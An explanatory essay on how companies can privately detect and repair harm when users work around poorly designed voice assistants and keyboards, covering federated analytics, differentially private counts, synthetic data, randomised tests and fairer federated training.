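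Privacy methods can also make newer data available. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), privacy rules had limited the makers of the SwiftKey phone keyboard to typing data from 2018 or earlier, until differential privacy allowed them to train on more recent data. A keyboard trained only on the old data would have missed words that came into use later, and users would have had to work around the gaps.

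Federated training among hospitals also avoids some of the difficulties that phones create, because each hospital can still read its own records and may know its patients' language and ethnicity. It could check whether doctors ignore an alert because it is badly timed, or whether patients miss appointments because they can't get there. But a hospital might not realise that its alert is poorly designed, because it has only seen how doctors respond to that design. If the hospitals also shared how often doctors override each alert, a hospital with an unusually high rate could look at how the others designed theirs.

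## How can the harm be found and repaired while data stay private?

Hospitals can compare how often their doctors override an alert without sharing any patient's record. Similarly, each phone can search its own history for signs that its user is working around bad design, and the company needs to see only the totals. If the totals reveal a problem, the company can change the product, collect better data or change how the model learns.

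### Signs of coping that a phone can count

Software on the timer user's phone could detect the failed spoken requests and the typing that followed without engineers seeing them. Google calls this kind of work *federated analytics*. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) describe it in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* as analysing raw data on users' devices so that engineers get only the combined results.

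Several kinds of behaviour could be worth counting:

| Sign | What the phone could count | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick repeats | Similar requests less than 45 seconds apart | The room was noisy |
| Undoing | Automatic corrections that the user reverses at once | The user had a change of mind |
| Switching input | Typed requests soon after a failed spoken one | Someone else came into the room |
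| Abandonment | A month without using a feature after several failures | The user no longer needs it |
| Mass deletion | A cleared history | The user is about to sell the phone |

None of these signs proves that a person is coping. Suppose an assistant serves 10% of its users badly, and 60% of those users switch from speech to typing in a given week, compared with 10% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 60 badly served people and 90 others would switch. A company that treated every switch as a workaround would be wrong more often than right. But if users of one language setting switch six times as often as the rest, engineers at least know to investigate that setting.

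Some of these counts are themselves sensitive. If a woman clears her history to hide it from relatives who share her phone, a record on the phone that she did so could expose her. The phone would have to report the event without keeping a readable trace of it, or not count it at all.

People who cope well may show none of these signs. Someone who puts on an American accent before asking for a timer may get it on the first try, so the phone has no failed attempts to count.

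### How phones can report only totals

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that Google uses for private counts. For a voice assistant, it could work like this:

1. An engineer writes a question for the phones, such as "Did the user type a request within a minute of a failed spoken one this week?"
2. Each phone works out its own answer and adds a few categories, such as the app version and language setting.
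3. The phone encrypts this short message and uploads it with a list of the programs that may process it.
4. Those programs run on protected hardware, where they add up the answers in each category and then add noise.
5. The engineer receives a table of noisy totals.

The engineer can let the system discover the categories or list them in advance. If the system discovers them, it leaves out those with very low counts, because even the name of a rare category could reveal something about a person. A small group can therefore disappear from the table. An engineer who suspects a problem with a particular language setting should list that setting in advance, although the noise may still hide a small excess.

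Another safeguard, a cap on how much each upload can add to a total, could hide the people who struggle most. If the engineer doesn't choose a cap, the system picks one near the 83rd percentile. Suppose 95% of phones record one repeated request a week, and the other 5%, whose owners the assistant often misunderstands, record 20. The automatic cap would be 1, so each 20 would count as 1. The engineer can avoid this by instead counting the phones with more than five repeats, since each phone then adds at most 1 anyway.

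Cheu and colleagues describe a privacy guarantee that covers one upload at a time. If a phone uploads data for the same question every week for ten weeks, its total privacy budget is ten times that of a single upload. They plan to let engineers extend the guarantee to a longer period of each user's data.

Protected hardware can also leak information, for example through the timing of its programs. A newer Google system, which Gascón and Raykova describe, keeps individual answers encrypted until the servers have added them up, so a hardware leak would not expose them. Phones submit their data in a single message, whereas older systems required them to stay online for several rounds. This should make it easier to include people with poor connections.

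Some workarounds are hard to count with a fixed rule. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a language model on the protected hardware can read each upload and answer a question such as "is the user frustrated?" Only noisy totals of the answers leave the hardware. Google uses this method in its Recorder app to sort transcripts by topic, for users who have agreed to share them.

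An engineer could ask such a model whether a user had reworded a request because the assistant misunderstood it. But the model reads each upload separately, so the failed request and the new one would have to be in the same upload. The model might also misunderstand the same dialects as the assistant. Someone who calmly repeats a request for the fourth time may not sound frustrated. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a private method that groups conversations, extracts keywords and has a language model write summaries.

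### Reading invented examples instead of real ones

A count can show that people with one kind of phone often switch to typing, but not why. An engineer with a central log would probably read some examples to find out. For data that stay on phones, *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests reading artificial examples instead. These come from a *generative model*, trained on the phones, which produces new text or images that resemble its training data. Differential privacy limits what the model can reveal about any one person.

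Researchers planted faults in simulated systems to test whether a model trained on private data could help engineers find them. In one test, faulty keyboard software joined the first two words of 10% of sentences, so that "Good day" became a single unknown word. An engineer would notice that unknown words had become more common, but couldn't look at them because the data were private. The researchers trained a model on just the unknown words, and its most likely outputs included "i have" and "i am". The spaces inside these supposedly single words showed that the software was failing to separate words.

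Another test is closer to the problem of users coping with bad design. In it, a banking app reads the handwriting on photographed cheques, and an update inverts the colours on half of the phones. Engineers would see that users were correcting the app more often, but not why. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on phones where the app worked well and another on phones where it worked badly. Comparing the generators' images made the inverted colours obvious.

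This method sorts phones by how well the app works, so nobody has to know who owns them. To find workarounds, however, engineers would have to sort phones by signs that people are coping with a problem. A model that always predicts typing is very accurate for the person with the timer, so the current method would put that person's phone in the group where everything works. A generator trained on spoken requests that came just before typing might produce many half-finished commands, which would suggest that the assistant was cutting people off.

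The image test had only 3,400 simulated users, too few for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that an app would need about 2 million users for a good guarantee, including 250,000 in the group where it worked well and 1.25 million in the group where it worked badly. They also say faults affecting only a small amount of data remain difficult. A problem that affects a few thousand speakers of one dialect would probably be too rare for this method.

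Newer methods start with a large language model, which already writes fluently. In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (2025), Hou, Wang and colleagues have the model write several texts for each of many prompts. Phones score how closely each text resembles their own data, and the server receives only noisy totals of the scores. The server then trains the model to make higher-scoring texts more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.

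They aimed to produce training data for a small model that could run on phones. On abstracts of biology papers, their method closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic methods and 10% for private federated learning. But because the server combines scores from many phones, text that resembles most people's data will tend to score best. This is useful for training a keyboard, but less useful for finding problems that affect a minority.

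*Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs to contact each phone at most twice. It groups texts by meaning and produces artificial text only from groups with many members. In the paper's tests, the method was about as useful as a leading one that requires all the texts to be in one place.

It is also designed to avoid producing anything close to a rare text. Suppose the method treats a text as rare if fewer than 100 texts have a similar meaning, and 60 people describe the same failure in similar words. With high probability, the method will produce nothing like their descriptions. This protects people with unusual problems from exposure, but it could also keep engineers from learning about those problems.

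### Making an option easier for some users

Giving a better speech recogniser to randomly chosen users can show whether they had been typing because speech was too much trouble. Phones can run this test privately, because each one has to report only which recogniser it had and whether its owner spoke or typed. The company doesn't need to know anyone's dialect. In the earlier example, the assistant often failed a tenth of its users, who chose voice 27% of the time. If a better recogniser raised this to 50% and made no difference to anyone else, the overall voice share would rise by about 2.3 percentage points. With 10,000 phones in each half of the test and one choice per phone, chance would typically cause a difference of about 0.65 points. Private counts with an *ε* of 0.1 would add only about 0.2 points of noise, so the company could still detect the improvement.

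A better recogniser may take years to build, but a company can test smaller changes sooner. It could let some users hold down a button while they speak, or show them the transcript so they can correct one word instead of repeating everything. Making speech harder for randomly chosen users would provide similar information, but it would burden people who may already be struggling.

Companies run many live tests, but usually to find out which version people use more. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google improved a model that corrects text people type on their phones. The researchers asked a large language model to imagine teaching English grammar to high-school students and to add typical mistakes to correct sentences. Software then added typing errors. The researchers used live tests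 of ten earlier models to work out how much weight to give each artificial example, so that a model's score on the examples would better predict how often users accept its corrections.

The resulting model improved the main measures in a live test by 2.47% to 7.18%, which is good evidence that users accepted more of its suggestions. But if the model treats a dialect form as a grammatical mistake, some people may accept the standard form because repeatedly rejecting corrections is tiresome. The test would count this as a success. Zhang and colleagues did not try to distinguish this kind of acceptance from approval.

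### Finding people who have left

Counts, synthetic examples and live tests all depend on phones that still run the product. An app can count people who stop using one feature, but it can't report anything after someone deletes it. A company has to look outside its own data to find people who have deleted the app.

To help interpret its private totals, a company could pay a panel of volunteers to share their full histories and explain which actions were workarounds. Suppose panel members who speak a dialect say that 8 in 10 of their switches to typing were workarounds, compared with 2 in 10 for other members. The company could use these figures to estimate how many of the switches in its totals were workarounds.

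Many people might be willing to help. When Liang and Wassink asked 212 dialect speakers whether they would give voice samples to improve recognition, 75.5% said yes and another 17.9% said maybe. Willingness ranged from 61.9% in Atlanta to 88.1% in Miami Beach. Fewer people might join a panel that let researchers examine their phones for a month, since that is harder than agreeing to give voice samples in a survey. All the participants regularly used voice technology. To include people who have stopped using it, a panel would have to recruit through places such as community centres and speech clinics, and ask what they had given up.

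Some people complain in public. In *Unveiling Inclusiveness-Related User Feedback in Mobile Applications*, Arony, Li and colleagues read over 22,000 posts about 50 popular apps and found about 1,200 from people who felt that an app excluded them or a group they belonged to. These complaints made up about 15% of the Reddit posts, 8% of the Google Play reviews and less than 1% of the posts on X.

Some of the posts describe workarounds. One person could not get Hulu, a video service, to start over wi-fi, so they opened the app and loaded each show over the mobile network before switching to wi-fi. A model trained on Hulu's logs could wrongly learn that this person likes to start watching when away from home.

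In another post, a blind person described trying to open an account with Discord, a chat service. They couldn't do Discord's visual test to check that they were not a robot, the text version was too hard, and the accessibility option didn't work. They gave up before they had an account, so no log of how people use Discord would include them.

A company could have a language model search for such posts. Arony and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without examples, it found 61% of the relevant posts, and 92% of the posts it selected were relevant. After training on 1,200 labelled posts, it found 78%, but only 28% of its selections were relevant. Newer models would probably do better, though someone would still have to check the results.

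Public posts are a poor measure of how common a problem is. They leave out people who blame themselves for a failure, as many of the Gulf Coast speakers did, and people who don't want to mention a disability in public. The researchers also counted complaints about prices and suspended accounts, and they recorded what people believed had happened without checking it. The posts are most useful for finding problems that nobody at the company has thought to count.

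### Repairing the product

The most direct repair is to remove the difficulty that people are working around. Inspectors can look for such difficulties before a product has any users, so the search requires no private data. Arony and colleagues describe GenderMag, a method developed by Burnett and others, in which inspectors examine software from the point of view of invented users. These users differ in five characteristics that tend to vary between men and women.

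Makers of problem-solving software often assume that people will discover features by tinkering, which men tend to like more than women do. By imagining a user who dislikes tinkering, an inspector may notice that this person would never find an important button. The same check could show that a voice button is harder to find when it is hidden in a menu.

According to Arony and colleagues, a GenderMag inspection of a commercial product found biases and led to changes that made it more inclusive. They also cite a project in which Guizani and others looked for the cause and location of each problem in open-source software before fixing it, which reduced "inclusivity bugs" by 90%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single project. Inspectors who think mainly about gender could also miss problems with accents or screen readers, so they would need invented users who have those problems,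 and preferably real users too.

A repair for one group can inconvenience another. If a voice assistant waits through longer pauses before responding, it will cut off fewer people who stutter but keep everyone else waiting. Making the longer wait an optional setting would avoid this, if people can find it. A button to hold down while speaking lets each person control the timing.

Changing a product can also break the workarounds that people depend on. A deaf user of the messaging app Telegram had been using an automated service to turn voice messages into text. The service stopped working after an update, and the user complained that transcription now required a paid subscription. If Telegram had counted the people using the old service, it could have kept the service running until they had something at least as good.

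### Collecting speech that people haven't adapted

Speech recognition can't improve much for a group without recordings of how its members normally speak. Besides surveying people who stutter, Lea and colleagues recorded 91 people who stutter giving commands and dictating. They used the results to adjust when an existing recogniser stops listening, how it chooses between possible words, and how it removes repetitions from the transcript. The adjusted system cut people off 79.1% less often, and its word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%.

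This is strong evidence that even a small number of the right recordings can lead to large improvements. The researchers measured the improvement on recordings, so the study doesn't show how many people would return to a voice assistant they had given up on.

Recordings of people talking to the existing product would contain the adaptations the company is trying to avoid. Cohn and Mengesha found that people speak differently even to an imaginary assistant. The company would do better to record people talking to a friend or relative and have someone who knows the dialect transcribe the recordings.

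The earlier example of accents on a line shows how much such recordings could help. The majority was at 0, the minority was at 1, and adapted speech left the recogniser at about 0.022. If the company added natural recordings from the minority equal to a tenth of its existing data, the recogniser would move to about 0.12. That is slightly closer to the minority than it would have been if they had never adapted their speech to it and the company had added nothing. Real recognisers can learn several accents at once, so they don't have to settle at a point between them, but they still need examples of each accent.

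The people who provide the recordings are often those who have already lost the most time to the product and been most embarrassed by it. One participant in Atlanta told Liang and Wassink about feeling "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" because of voice technology. This person was still willing to give voice samples so that devices would work "for people like me", but expected to be paid. Liang and Wassink argue that companies should pay contributors and give their communities a say in how the technology develops. A community advisory board in Seattle reviewed Liang and Wassink's questionnaire before they used it.

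Of the 207 people who answered a question about prices, 63.3% said they would pay for better recognition of their dialect. This shows how much they value it, but charging them would make them pay extra for something other customers already get.

### Changing what the model learns

While the product still has faults, its makers can stop the model from treating every workaround as a preference. Phones can help because they hold the whole sequence of events. Before computing its update, a phone could give typed requests that followed failed attempts to speak less weight as evidence that its owner likes typing. The company would never see the sequence. But this would miss people who stopped trying to speak long ago and now type every time.

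The model could also allow for the effort directly. In the earlier example, the learner went wrong because it ignored *c*, the extra effort that voice takes. If a randomised test provides an estimate of *c*, the learner can use it to work out *v*, how much more people value voice than typing:

*v* = log(voice share ÷ typing share) + *c*

The logarithm is −1 for the badly served group, which speaks 27% of the time. Adding 2 units of effort gives the correct *v* of 1.

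But the estimate of *c* has to fit the person. Someone the assistant understands perfectly may also type 73% of the time, just because they like typing. If the learner added 2 units for this person too, it would wrongly infer that they prefer to speak. Any error in *c* also causes an equal error in *v*, so the company would have to repeat the test whenever the product changed.

Other methods try to make federated training fairer by giving more weight to the phones that the model serves worst. In *q-fair federated learning*, each phone's weight depends on its loss, a measure of the model's errors on that phone:

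relative weight of a phone's update = loss^*q*

When *q* is 0, a phone's loss doesn't affect its weight, and when *q* is 1, a phone with three times the loss gets three times the weight. In speech recognition with correct transcripts, the extra weight would help a group whose speech is misrecognized more often.

The method could do harm if the model predicts whether people will speak or type. The well-served users choose voice 73% of the time, so even the best prediction for them has an average log loss of about 0.58. After the company hides the voice button from the other group, those users type 88% of the time, so the best prediction for them has a loss of about 0.37. With a *q* of 1, the method would give each of their phones about 37% less weight than a well-served user's phone, because bad design has made their behaviour easier to predict.

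Recent improvements to private training have the same limitation. The bounded clipping method from 2025, for instance, raised accuracy for the worst-served class. Higher accuracy helps if the data reflect what people want, but a more accurate model of workarounds may only make them harder to notice. A company would first have to find out which kind of data it has, for example by asking the panel.

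### When does personalisation help?

A model that adapts to each person can make the original option easier to use or help people avoid it. Both may be useful, but only the first removes the need for a workaround. For example, an assistant that has only heard a family mispronounce their relatives' names may just get better at recognising the mispronunciations. The family would have to teach it the correct pronunciations, for instance by saying each name once and choosing the matching contact.

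Opening the keyboard first suits many people, but like hiding the voice button in a menu, it could keep some people typing even after the company had fixed the recogniser. A recogniser that adapted to their speech would instead make speaking easier.

A company can reduce this danger by treating such settings as temporary. After a major improvement to speech recognition, the phone could show the voice button again for a few weeks and give less weight to what its owner did before. It could also explain why the keyboard opens first and let the owner change this. Asking everyone to check their settings regularly would be a burden, so the phone should ask mainly after a change that might affect the answer.

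### Does the company need to know who belongs to which group?

Group labels would make many of these problems easier to find, but they can put people at risk. A list of people who stutter, or who belong to an ethnic minority, could harm them if it leaked or the company used it for another purpose. Guessing the labels from people's voices would also be intrusive, and the guesses would sometimes be wrong.

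Letting people choose their own label and keeping it on the phone would be safer. The phone could use the label to sort its answers into the right category, so the company would learn how often speakers of a dialect give up on voice features without learning who they are. Relatives who share the phone might still see the label. People with the most to hide would probably leave it blank, so the results could underestimate how many people are struggling.

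The company could instead sort phones by what happens on them, such as failed requests that end in typing. This requires no labels and could also reveal problems that aren't confined to a familiar group. But the company might know that thousands of people were struggling without realising that most of them spoke the same dialect. To find that out, it would have to ask some of them, and it should pay them for their help.
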